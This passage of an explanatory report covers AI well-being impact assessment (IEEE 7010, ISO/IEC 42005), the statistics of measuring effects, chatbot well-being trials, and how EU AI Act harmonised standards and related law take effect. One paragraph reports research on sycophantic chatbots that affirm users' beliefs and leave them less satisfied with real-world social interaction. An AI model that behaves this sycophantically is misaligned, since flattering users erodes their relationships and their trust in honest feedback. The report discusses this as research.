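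The paper states that the indicators and the company's actions are hypothetical, although the uses of AI and the conflicts over land are based on real ones. The example therefore illustrates how an assessment could broaden what a company considers, but it isn't evidence that one has done so. The paper also concedes that guidance is currently the hardest part, because no table can match each harm to a technical remedy. It recommends developing advice for particular industries and types of system.

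### How ISO/IEC 42005 differs

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, explains how organisations that develop, provide or use AI can carry out and record the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Like IEEE 7010, it covers benefits as well as harms, and includes effects beyond the system's users.

| | IEEE 7010 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisation assesses | Changes in people's well-being, in twelve domains | Actual and foreseeable effects on individuals, groups and society, including those of failures and misuse |
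| Whom it consults | Users and other affected people, for example in interviews and focus groups | It identifies the relevant interested parties, and has more freedom in how to involve them |
| What it records | The source, reason, domain and adaptation for each indicator, a data collection plan, and data from before and after launch | The system's purpose and uses, its data and models, where it operates, whom it affects, the benefits and harms, and the measures taken |

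The taxi company could use both ISO/IEC 42005 and IEEE 7010. In its ISO/IEC 42005 record, it might predict that pedestrians near schools could become anxious because they wouldn't know whether a taxi had seen them, and say that it would fit a light to reduce this anxiety. The record would also describe the data used to train the taxis, which a well-being dashboard doesn't cover. Using IEEE 7010, the company would compare anxiety scores from before and after the launch to check whether its prediction was right and whether the light helped.

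In their forest paper, Schiff and colleagues argue that an impact assessment has to measure effects as well as speculate about them, and they criticise tools that are used to predict harms but not to check whether they occur. Prediction is still important, because a company that waits for survey results before it acts has already exposed people to the harm. ISO/IEC 42005 also provides for monitoring and review after launch.

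Companies have a stronger commercial reason to use ISO/IEC 42005 than to carry out a well-being assessment, because ISO/IEC 42005 helps them qualify for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a well-being assessment brings no comparable certificate. EU law will also require some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, and they will probably look first for a method that lets them use the same paperwork for both.

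### Who has used IEEE 7010?

There is little public evidence that anyone has used IEEE 7010 on a real product. Schiff and colleagues knew of no case studies in 2020, and *IEEE 7010-2020*, the standard's entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists no use cases. The catalogue relies on users to submit their experiences, so the lack of use cases is only weak evidence that the standard is unused. A company may use IEEE 7010 without telling the OECD, especially if the results are unfavourable.

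The forest paper describes two problems that could help explain a slow start. It cites a 2019 review that found 106 tools and methods for responsible AI, more than most engineers have time to compare. It also points out that the people who think about a product's wider effects often work in a different department from the people who build it. Applying IEEE 7010 takes both groups, because an engineer can't easily arrange a focus group with bus passengers and a social responsibility officer can't change how a taxi approaches a crossing.

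IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Environmental Social Governance (ESG) and Social Development Goal (SDG)* describes P7010.1, a follow-up project that IEEE authorised in November 2021. The project would give organisations steps for applying IEEE 7010 to their environmental, social and governance targets, and would point to well-known indicators rather than set new metrics. One of its stated purposes is to validate IEEE 7010 through expanded use, which suggests that in 2021 IEEE still saw a need for practical experience with it. IEEE lists the project as active, although under the usual four-year limit it would have needed an extension to continue beyond 2025.

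IEEE 7010 could become more attractive if it were connected to corporate targets, because many companies already report on them. According to the IEEE Global Initiative, more than 10,000 companies use the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative alone. But attention could then shift from the product to the company as a whole. If the taxi operator also runs a large parcel business, a drop in taxi drivers' earnings might go unnoticed in a company-wide report. The operator would need to keep a separate dashboard for the taxis.

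IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* describes a second effort, which is open to companies, academics, community organisations, trade unions and others. The effort builds on IEEE 7010 and the well-being chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The group may produce guides for companies, policymakers and local institutions such as schools and faith groups, run workshops, and propose further standards. It also plans material for AI developers on malicious and unintended uses.

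These are examples of potential work and don't show what the group has completed. The initiative also aims to "provably align" technology with human well-being, which is ambitious for a method with so few documented uses. More guides would make IEEE 7010 easier to follow, but a completed assessment of a real product, with figures from before and after launch, would probably do more to convince companies that the work is worth the cost.

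## Can a well-being assessment show what the system caused?

Figures from before and after a system's launch can show that people's well-being changed, but not why. A rent rise, a cold winter or a factory closure can affect the same indicators. To find the system's effect, an assessor has to estimate what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly.

### The shuttle calculation

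Suppose a company introduces driverless shuttles in one district of a city. Before the launch and again a year later, it asks residents how satisfied they are with their community, on a ten-point scale. It asks the same question in a similar district without shuttles. The figures are invented:

| District | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With shuttles | 6.8 | 6.5 | −0.3 |
| Without shuttles | 6.9 | 6.7 | −0.2 |

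The simple before-and-after comparison suggests that the shuttles lowered satisfaction by 0.3 points. Subtracting the change in the other district, as in the comparison of hospitals with and without certificates, leaves a much smaller effect:

(6.5 − 6.8) − (6.7 − 6.9) = −0.1

This method, which statisticians call difference-in-differences, can also reverse the sign of a result. If satisfaction in the other district had fallen by 0.5 points, the same 0.3-point fall would count as a benefit of 0.2 points. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial of a well-being app for American college students, tested for both a rise in well-being and protection against a decline.

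As with the hospitals, the calculation works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, an assumption called parallel trends.

Earlier surveys can cast doubt on the comparison between the two districts. If the shuttle district was already losing 0.1 points a year relative to the other, the shuttles may have had no effect. Even if the two districts' scores had followed the same trend for years, the closure of the shuttle district's only supermarket in the month of the launch would make the comparison misleading.

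The shuttles can also affect the comparison district. If the bus company loses passengers to them and cuts a route that serves both districts, satisfaction falls in both, and the subtraction removes part of the harm the shuttles caused.

### How many people the company has to ask

An effect of 0.1 points is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 2, and the company surveys *n* different people in each district at each date. The standard error of the estimate is then 2 × 2 ÷ √*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. For an effect of 0.1, that gives:

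*n* = (2.8 × 4 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 12,500

With two districts and two dates, the company needs about 50,000 interviews. At £10 each, they would cost £500,000.

A smaller survey gives a less precise estimate. With 1,000 people in each sample, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of −0.1 runs from about −0.35 to +0.15. The company could truthfully report "no significant effect", even though the data would be compatible with a harm more than three times as large as the estimate. Readers of an assessment should therefore look for the interval as well as the conclusion.

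Asking the same people both times helps, because each person's usual level of satisfaction cancels out. If the correlation between their two answers is 0.6, about 5,000 people in each district are enough. But some may drop out before the second survey. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and only 439 of 1,182 answered the second survey about a year later. The study corrected for this loss statistically, but any such correction depends on assumptions about why people dropped out. In the shuttle district, for example, the residents most bothered by the shuttles might have moved away.

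Interviewing more residents doesn't make up for having only two districts. Suppose average satisfaction in two similar districts typically drifts apart by 0.1 points in a year for local reasons. A difference of 0.1 would then be normal even without shuttles, and interviewing every resident wouldn't change that. With ten districts with shuttles and ten without, the typical drift between the two groups' averages falls to about 0.03. If the company plans to launch in stages anyway, the city could draw lots to decide which districts get shuttles first. The later districts would provide a fair comparison until their own shuttles arrived.

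### What trials of chatbots have found

A chatbot company can randomly assign individual users to different versions of its product, which is much easier than randomly assigning districts. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked), making nine combinations.

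On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial and socialised slightly less with other people. The trial can't show that a chatbot caused either change, because every participant used one. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible causes. The simple comparison for the shuttles has the same weakness.

The comparisons between versions are stronger. People who used a voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 less lonely than people who used text. If those are points on the trial's loneliness scale, which runs from 1 to 4, the difference is tiny. The analysis also adjusted for how long people talked each day, but the voices increased that time, from 4.4 minutes with text to 5.6 and 6.2 with the two voices. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can bias a randomised comparison, because it compares unusually talkative text users with ordinary voice users.

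Fang and colleagues also found that people who talked to the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. Participants chose how long to talk, so this correlation doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes. The analysis accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot more.

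*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger pair of British studies that varied how much a chatbot behaves like a friend. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make some versions warm and personal and others cold and formal. They recruited 3,534 people and asked 2,028 of them to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

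After a month, the warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional health compared with the cold ones (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which covers loneliness and social connections, the estimate was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Intervals this narrow make a large average effect over four weeks unlikely. But these figures only compare one chatbot with another. The remaining 1,506 people, who talked to a chatbot only once, are a weaker comparison group because participants were not randomly assigned to the studies.

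The same trial shows why the timing of a survey matters. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The improvement in mood after each conversation with a warm version also faded over time. A company that surveyed its users only in the first week would overestimate how much they liked a warm chatbot.

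Isolating the effect of a chatbot requires a comparison group that doesn't use it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika and others to play word games over 21 days. Because both groups had a daily task, the comparison removes the effect of simply having one.

Another approach is to take the product away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and this group was still less lonely two weeks after the trial. Mood and wider psychological well-being did not change significantly. Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for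 help they would normally have got from AI.

This is better evidence about what established users lose or gain, but the result is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found, and small effects that just reach significance are often exaggerated. Also, 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group did, perhaps because the longer break earned a bonus of $80 and the shorter one less than $6. If the people who left the one-day group had become less lonely than those who stayed, the trial overstates the benefit of stopping, though an analysis that corrected for the uneven losses gave similar results. The trial also excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, and these may be the people who benefit most from using it.

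Zhao and colleagues found that heavy daily users gained no more from stopping than light users did. This is a reason to doubt that time spent with a chatbot explains why the heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial were lonely.

### How large an effect to expect

The invented shuttle effect of 0.1 points is 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers have detected effects of about this size, but they needed very large samples. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid more than 35,000 people to leave one of the two platforms before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks reported an emotional state 0.060 standard deviations better than people who left for one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041. According to an analysis the researchers cite, psychological treatments improve emotional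 state by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

Allcott and colleagues also applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data. The resulting estimates differed from the experimental results, and the direction of the error was unpredictable. This is a serious problem for well-being assessments because most will have to rely on non-experimental comparisons, and a company can't assume that its estimate will at least err on the cautious side.

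The Instagram result illustrates another problem, which is that testing many outcomes makes a chance finding more likely. The result was statistically significant by itself, but not once the researchers allowed for the 61 outcomes they were testing. A well-being dashboard has the same problem. If a company tests 20 independent indicators at the 5% level and its product affects none of them, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will show a "significant" change. The company should name its two or three most important indicators before it sees any data.

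Most trials are also short. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a combined analysis of 32 trials of AI emotional support, most of which had no follow-up beyond eight weeks. The analysis found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. A company that repeats its assessment every year could learn about effects that these trials were too short to detect, even if its comparison is weaker than theirs.

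### Objections that better design can answer

Critics object that national indicators are too coarse to reveal the effect of one product. IEEE 7010 partly addresses this by letting companies adapt indicators and survey the people most affected. But even local figures can't separate the effects of products introduced at the same time. If delivery robots and a new taxi app reach the shuttle district in the same month, the calculation measures the combined effect of all three. In their forest paper, Schiff and colleagues note that many harms come from the combined influence of many AI systems over time.

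Assessments of single products can all miss such harms. Suppose ten products each lower satisfaction by 0.02 points. To detect its own product's effect, each company would need about 314,000 people in each sample, more than most districts have. All ten could honestly report that they found nothing, while satisfaction fell by 0.2 points. A survey that compared districts with all ten products and districts with none would need only about 3,100 people per sample. A city is better placed than any of the companies to run it.

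Another objection is that an adapted indicator loses its validation, the evidence that a question measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose the company changes "How satisfied are you with your community?" to "How satisfied are you with your community since the shuttles arrived?" The new wording prompts people to think about shuttles, so their answers partly reflect their opinion of the company. The question also makes no sense in the district without shuttles. Schiff and colleagues say companies should stay as close as possible to validated indicators. If a change is unavoidable, the company can give a random half of respondents the old wording and the rest the new wording, then compare the answers to measure the effect of the change.

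The two chatbot trials and the study in which people gave up AI all used versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, so a company that uses it too can compare its results with theirs.

The objection about independence is harder to answer. A company that assesses its own product profits from a good result, and it chooses the indicators, the comparison district and the survey date. In the forest paper, Schiff and colleagues describe critics who suspect companies of promoting ethical principles to protect their reputation while avoiding real accountability. They themselves prefer the more charitable view that a company is a coalition of people with mixed motives. That is probably true of most companies, but it doesn't help a resident decide whether to believe a particular report.

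The Facebook and Instagram study offers a better answer. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked on it with unpaid outside academics, who had the final say on the analysis plan, the analysis and the text. Meta could not block publication. In March 2026 the team published its analysis code as *Code for "The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram"* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), so outsiders can see how it calculated the results. Meta still chose which users to invite, and some authors were Meta employees. Four of the chatbot trial's eleven authors were OpenAI employees.

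The shuttle company could make a similar agreement with a university. The university would register its plan before the launch and publish the results whatever they were. The company would still influence which questions researchers ask, so residents should have a say in the plan too.

### Disagreements about value

People can get used to bad conditions. Suppose a woman loses the bus that took her to choir practice. Her life satisfaction drops from 7 to 5, but two years later it is back to 7. She may have found something she likes just as much, or she may have stopped expecting to go out in the evening. Similarly, *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reports that psychological adaptation may help retired people cope with the loss of work, but that volunteering can also help, even for as little as an hour a week.

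To help tell these explanations apart, the company could survey people soon after the change as well as years later, and record how often they go out and whom they see. But if the woman is content but never leaves home in the evening, more data won't settle whether the harm is over. People who think well-being consists in how we judge our own lives will say she has recovered, while those who think it includes what we are able to do will disagree. IEEE 7010 includes both kinds of indicator, which makes the conflict visible but doesn't resolve it.

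People's choices can conflict with their well-being in a similar way. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of chatbots that tend to affirm whatever the user believes. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred this one because it made them feel understood. Yet after three weeks with such a chatbot, users reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. The researchers could measure both effects, but whether a company should respect users' preference or protect their friendships is an ethical question.

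An average can also hide losses to some people behind gains to others. The shuttle effect of −0.1 could mean that everyone is slightly less satisfied, or that four-fifths of residents gained 0.1 points and the rest lost 0.9. Effects do vary between groups. In the study by Allcott and colleagues, the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, although the researchers had not planned these comparisons. Kirk and colleagues found no average effect of warm chatbots on health, but they estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

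To find such losses, the company should recruit extra wheelchair users and announce in advance that it will report their results separately. If wheelchair users make up 2% of the district, a random sample of 12,500 people would include only about 250 of them, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.7 points in that group.

Whether the gains justify the losses is a separate question. Adding up everyone's points allows many small gains to offset a large loss to one person. A council could instead give more weight to people who were already badly off, or refuse to accept any loss of access for disabled residents, however much everyone else gained. Even if it adopted such a rule before the launch, it would have to defend the rule to the residents who lost out.

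## How does EU law give standards legal effect?

A company can sell its product in the European Union without following a technical standard, as long as it meets the law in some other way. But if it follows a standard that the European Commission has formally recognised, it doesn't have to prove from scratch that it has met the law. The EU has regulated toys, lifts and machines this way for decades, and in 2024 extended the method to AI through the AI Act.

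### From a legal duty to a presumption

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk. One is the triage of emergency patients, so the hospital's software in the earlier example would be high-risk. A system is also high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside assessment under one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The Act calls the software's supplier the provider and the hospital the deployer.

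The legislators wrote broad requirements without numerical thresholds. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't settle whether triage software that misses 2% of urgent patients is accurate enough.

The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write standards that fill in the detail of an EU law, known as harmonised standards. It sent its request for the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 prepares the drafts. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews whether the content reflects the law, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

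Article 40 then creates a presumption of conformity. Suppose a cited standard required suppliers to test triage software on 3,000 urgent patients and allowed it to miss at most 1% of them. If a supplier's software passed, a regulator who still thought it inaccurate would have to show why. Without the standard, the supplier would have to defend its choice of test and limit.

The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Following a standard on accuracy, for example, gives a supplier no presumption that its system meets the cybersecurity requirements. Harmonised standards normally include an annex that matches their clauses to the parts of the law they cover.

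A published standard also creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard for the AI Act, on quality management, and already called it harmonised. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the two bodies adopted it on 12 July, but it took effect as a harmonised standard only on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. Between those dates, a company could follow the finished text without gaining the presumption.

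Standards can also determine who checks a system. Providers of most systems in Annex III assess their own systems. A provider of biometric identification software can do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. Makers of some products can also avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards under the law for their sector. If the product contains high-risk AI, they can now do this only by also applying standards that cover all the AI requirements.

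### The Commission's fallback

The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies don't produce suitable standards. The European Commission's page *Article 41* lists four situations that allow this: the standards bodies refused the request, missed the deadline, paid too little attention to fundamental rights, or wrote something that doesn't match the request. In every case, there must also be no cited standard on the subject and none expected within a reasonable period.

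The second condition restricts the Commission considerably. JTC 21 has missed its original deadline of April 2025, but a draft due out next year arguably counts as a prospect. The Act's recitals (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) add that the Commission should consider a standard's technical complexity before responding to a delay in this way.

Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specifications.

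### How the Act's duties match the voluntary standards

The law firm Osborne Clarke publishes the current text of the Act, with the 2026 changes marked, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Four of its articles overlap with the standards on fail-safe design, governance and impact assessment:

| Duty in the AI Act | Who has it | Closest voluntary documents |
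|---|---|---|
| Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | IEEE 7009, ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
| Article 14: human oversight | Provider, through the design | ISO/IEC TS 8200 |
| Article 17: quality management | Provider | ISO/IEC 42001, IEEE 2863 |
| Article 27: fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some companies that deploy the system | ISO/IEC 42005 |
| No duty to measure well-being | Nobody | IEEE 7010 |

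Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It mentions fail-safe plans only as something that robustness "may" include, so a provider must achieve resilience but can choose how. IEEE 7009 would help a provider design a fail-safe plan and explain it to a regulator.

Under Article 14, people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard its output and interrupt it. When interrupted, the system must stop in a safe state, as in fail-safe engineering. For the triage software, a safe state could be a screen that hides all the ratings and tells nurses to assess every patient themselves. If the screen froze with the last ratings still showing, nurses might go on using them. The article also covers people's tendency to trust a machine too much, as with the tired nurse who accepts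 every rating.

Article 17 lists 13 things that a provider's quality management system must include, such as testing procedures, data management, incident reporting and a framework setting out who is accountable for what. IEEE 2863 covers a similar subject, but the Act leaves less to a board's judgement. In July 2026 the EU reworded the article so that the effort should be proportionate to the provider's size, particularly for small and medium-sized firms, but small firms must still ensure the same level of protection.

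Article 27 makes the deployer responsible for the fundamental rights impact assessment. A public hospital would have to carry it out before first using the triage software. The hospital would describe how and how often it will use the software, which groups of people the software could affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the software, and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how patients can complain. It would then notify the authority of the results. Since the July changes, the hospital can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment, and the Commission's AI Office has to provide a questionnaire to make the work easier.

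IEEE 7010 covers effects that this assessment can miss. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, but people can lose a great deal that falls outside these. The woman in the earlier example was worse off after losing her bus to choir practice, but it would be difficult to argue that anyone had infringed her rights. The Act's recitals name human well-being as the ultimate aim of AI, but recitals explain a law and don't create duties, so the Act doesn't require anyone to ask people how satisfied they are before and after a system's launch.

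A deployer can still use well-being data as evidence. If interviews show that patients who speak little of the local language have stopped coming to the emergency department, the hospital has found possible discrimination as well as a fall in well-being, and could update its rights assessment. It has no legal reason to collect data for an IEEE 7010 dashboard that are unrelated to rights or safety, such as how often older residents see their friends.

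### Why an ISO or IEEE standard isn't enough

A document creates a presumption of conformity only if it is a European standard, was written at the Commission's request and is cited in the Official Journal. IEEE 7009 meets none of these conditions. ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard, but CEN adopted it unchanged, and the Commission considers it unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act.

An international standard can gain legal effect in the EU. ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine control systems, became a European standard, and the Commission cited it under machinery law. A European machine builder who follows the cited edition is therefore presumed to meet the legal requirements that it covers.

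Even if the EU has adopted a standard, a regulator doesn't have to presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements unless the standard is cited in the Official Journal. Without that citation, the company can still use the standard as evidence. People can easily mistake adoption for citation. In November 2026, Chinese officials announced that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality for AI, developed under China's leadership, and that it would be an important basis for assessing conformity with European requirements. *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports the announcement but doesn't mention a citation in the Official Journal.

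The Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house scientific service, has compared both families of documents with the Act. Its 2023 analysis of IEEE standards found technical detail in several of them that European drafters could use. The analysis assessed the standards' content but gave them no legal status, and it came out a year before IEEE 7009. In a 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Centre described where existing international work falls short. It was concerned that this work focuses on risks to the organisation, which is also the Commission's concern about ISO/IEC 42001. It said the Act needs requirements for the AI system itself that are specific enough to check.

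Despite these criticisms, the international standards can still help a European company. A supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 management system already keeps many of the records it will need under the Act, but it still has to compare them with the Act article by article and fill the gaps.

### What EN 18286 adds

EN 18286, the quality management standard that the Commission cited in October, is meant to fill those gaps for Article 17. It applies to providers of AI systems in any sector. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith described the draft as "home-grown" and explained that quality here means compliance.

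ISO/IEC 42001 lets a triage supplier set its own objectives and limit its management system to, say, invoicing. But Article 17 of the AI Act applies to the supplier because it sells high-risk software, so a quality management system that left out the triage product would not help it comply.

As a deployer, the hospital has to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the software and monitor how it works. EN 18286, which the supplier uses, doesn't cover these duties, but the hospital could use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise them.

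CEN-CENELEC exaggerates in claiming that the new standard "changes everything". Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how a company runs, so the standards for risk management, data, accuracy and robustness have to cover the software itself.

The wording of the Act also leaves some doubt about how much legal weight EN 18286 carries. Article 40 provides a presumption for Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the European Commission's standardisation request accordingly refers to Articles 9 to 15, but Article 17 is in Section 3. In July 2026 the EU added a paragraph to Article 40, about future standards for meeting several laws at once, that refers to a presumption for both sections. Since the Commission has also cited EN 18286, regulators will probably accept it for Article 17. If one refused, a court might have to decide. The Commission's fallback power to write common specifications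 for high-risk systems also covers only Section 2.

### Which standards are ready

As of December 2026, EN 18286 appears to be the only standard the Commission has cited for the AI Act. Several others were still drafts in the latest available information. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard, and an "enquiry" is the public consultation on such a draft.

| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
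|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In enquiry from 7 May 2026, publication listed for 12 January 2027 |
| Logging of events | prEN 18229-1 | In enquiry from 28 May 2026, publication listed for 30 May 2027 |

The risk management entry comes from the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The other two drafts are listed in iTeh Standards' online catalogue as *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. Both listings date from about June, so the planned dates may have changed since. JTC 21 is also working on accuracy and robustness, the part of its programme closest to IEEE 7009.

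Because of the delays, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that JTC 21 could skip the usual formal vote on some of the late drafts if the enquiry was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. If JTC 21 skips the vote, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version.

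Skipping the vote saves months, but it makes the enquiry less effective at correcting mistakes. Suppose a patients' group points out that a draft's accuracy test includes nobody over 80. Under this shortcut, JTC 21 would publish the test unchanged and start work on a correction afterwards. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, so its review matters more when there is no vote.

### How the late standards delayed the law

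Duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start depend on the availability of standards or other support, according to the copy of its proposal published by the Austrian Parliament. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

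The Omnibus cites delays in the standards and in the appointment of national authorities as reasons for the change. It also mentions the lack of common specifications, which the Commission itself was responsible for writing.

A floating date would have let companies on the standards committees postpone their own legal duties by working slowly. Fixed dates remove this incentive to delay. However, the duties will start even if the standards are late again, and providers would then have to show compliance without a presumption of conformity.

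The timetable is already tight. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the logging standard appears on 30 May 2027 and citation takes as long, the Commission will cite it around the start of September. A supplier of triage software would then have about three months to adapt its product before its duties began, and it would probably have to start work from the draft standard.

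Triage software will often also be a medical device, so it could be high-risk both through its use under Annex III and through medical device law under Annex I. The Omnibus specifies that the provider of such a system follows the assessment procedure in the product law, but it doesn't explicitly state which start date applies. A cautious supplier would plan for December 2027.

Systems already on the market when the duties start get more time. If a supplier lawfully sells the first copy of its triage software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version after the duties start, until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private clinic could in principle use an unchanged version indefinitely. For software that suppliers update often, how long the exemption lasts will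 depend largely on what regulators count as a significant change.

### Robots and the Machinery Regulation

A pavement delivery robot will usually count as machinery under EU law. From 20 January 2027 its maker must follow the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and works in the same way as the AI Act. The regulation's essential health and safety requirements are in its Annex III, which is unrelated to the AI Act's Annex III. The Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025), a trade article on new machinery standards, explains that makers who follow the cited standards gain a presumption of conformity, which they can use to support the CE mark that the product needs.

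Some of these requirements resemble a fail-safe standard for robots. A machine that works with some autonomy must not go beyond its defined task and movement space. Autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from it remotely and stop it, restart it or send it to a safe position. If the delivery robot's forward sensor failed halfway across a road, its operator would need to send it to a safe position.

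The regulation also requires an outside assessment of safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. A robot that keeps learning on the street would clearly fall under this rule. It is less obvious whether the rule covers a network that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory, as most pedestrian detectors do.

Until July 2026, such a robot could have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the full set of high-risk duties in the AI Act. The Omnibus removed most of the overlap by moving machinery to a different part of Annex I, where the AI Act's duties don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on robustness, human oversight, quality management, monitoring and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

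Until the Commission cites separate AI standards for machinery, a maker can rely on those cited under the AI Act. For example, if the Commission cites JTC 21's robustness standard in 2027, a robot maker could use it to gain a presumption of conformity with machinery law. A maker who follows only IEEE 7009 would still have to explain to an assessor how each part of the fail-safe design meets the legal requirements.

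The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. Software that detects pedestrians still qualifies, because its purpose is to prevent injury. Software that only chooses a delivery robot's fastest route serves efficiency, so it no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger people. A route planner that could send the robot onto a motorway, for example, would still be a safety component.

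Driverless cars have their own type-approval rules and were already in the part of the AI Act's Annex I to which machinery has now moved. The Act therefore affects them mainly through future changes to vehicle law.

### Should private bodies give content to rights law?

Engineers have long written standards for the strength of lift cables, with little public controversy. Under the AI Act, similar committees also deal with discrimination. Suppose the triage software misses 2% of urgent patients overall but 6% of those who speak little of the local language. A standard could require suppliers only to measure that difference, or also to keep it below a limit. Any limit would be partly a judgement about how unequal a service may be, and critics object to a private committee making that judgement, especially one in which companies hold most of the seats.

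The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has ruled twice on the status of harmonised standards. *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) concerned crushed stone bought for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which can swell, and the building's floors and ceilings cracked. The Court ruled that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. It noted that the Commission requests and monitors such standards, and that they gain legal effect only when their references are published in the Journal.

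The ruling also limited the standard's legal effect by leaving Irish judges free to decide under national contract law whether the stone had been fit to sell. By the same reasoning, a hospital that sued its triage supplier for breach of contract wouldn't lose just because the supplier had followed EN 18286.

If standards are part of the law, people need to be able to read them. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused because of copyright. The Court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, since citizens may need the standards to check whether a product complies with the law.

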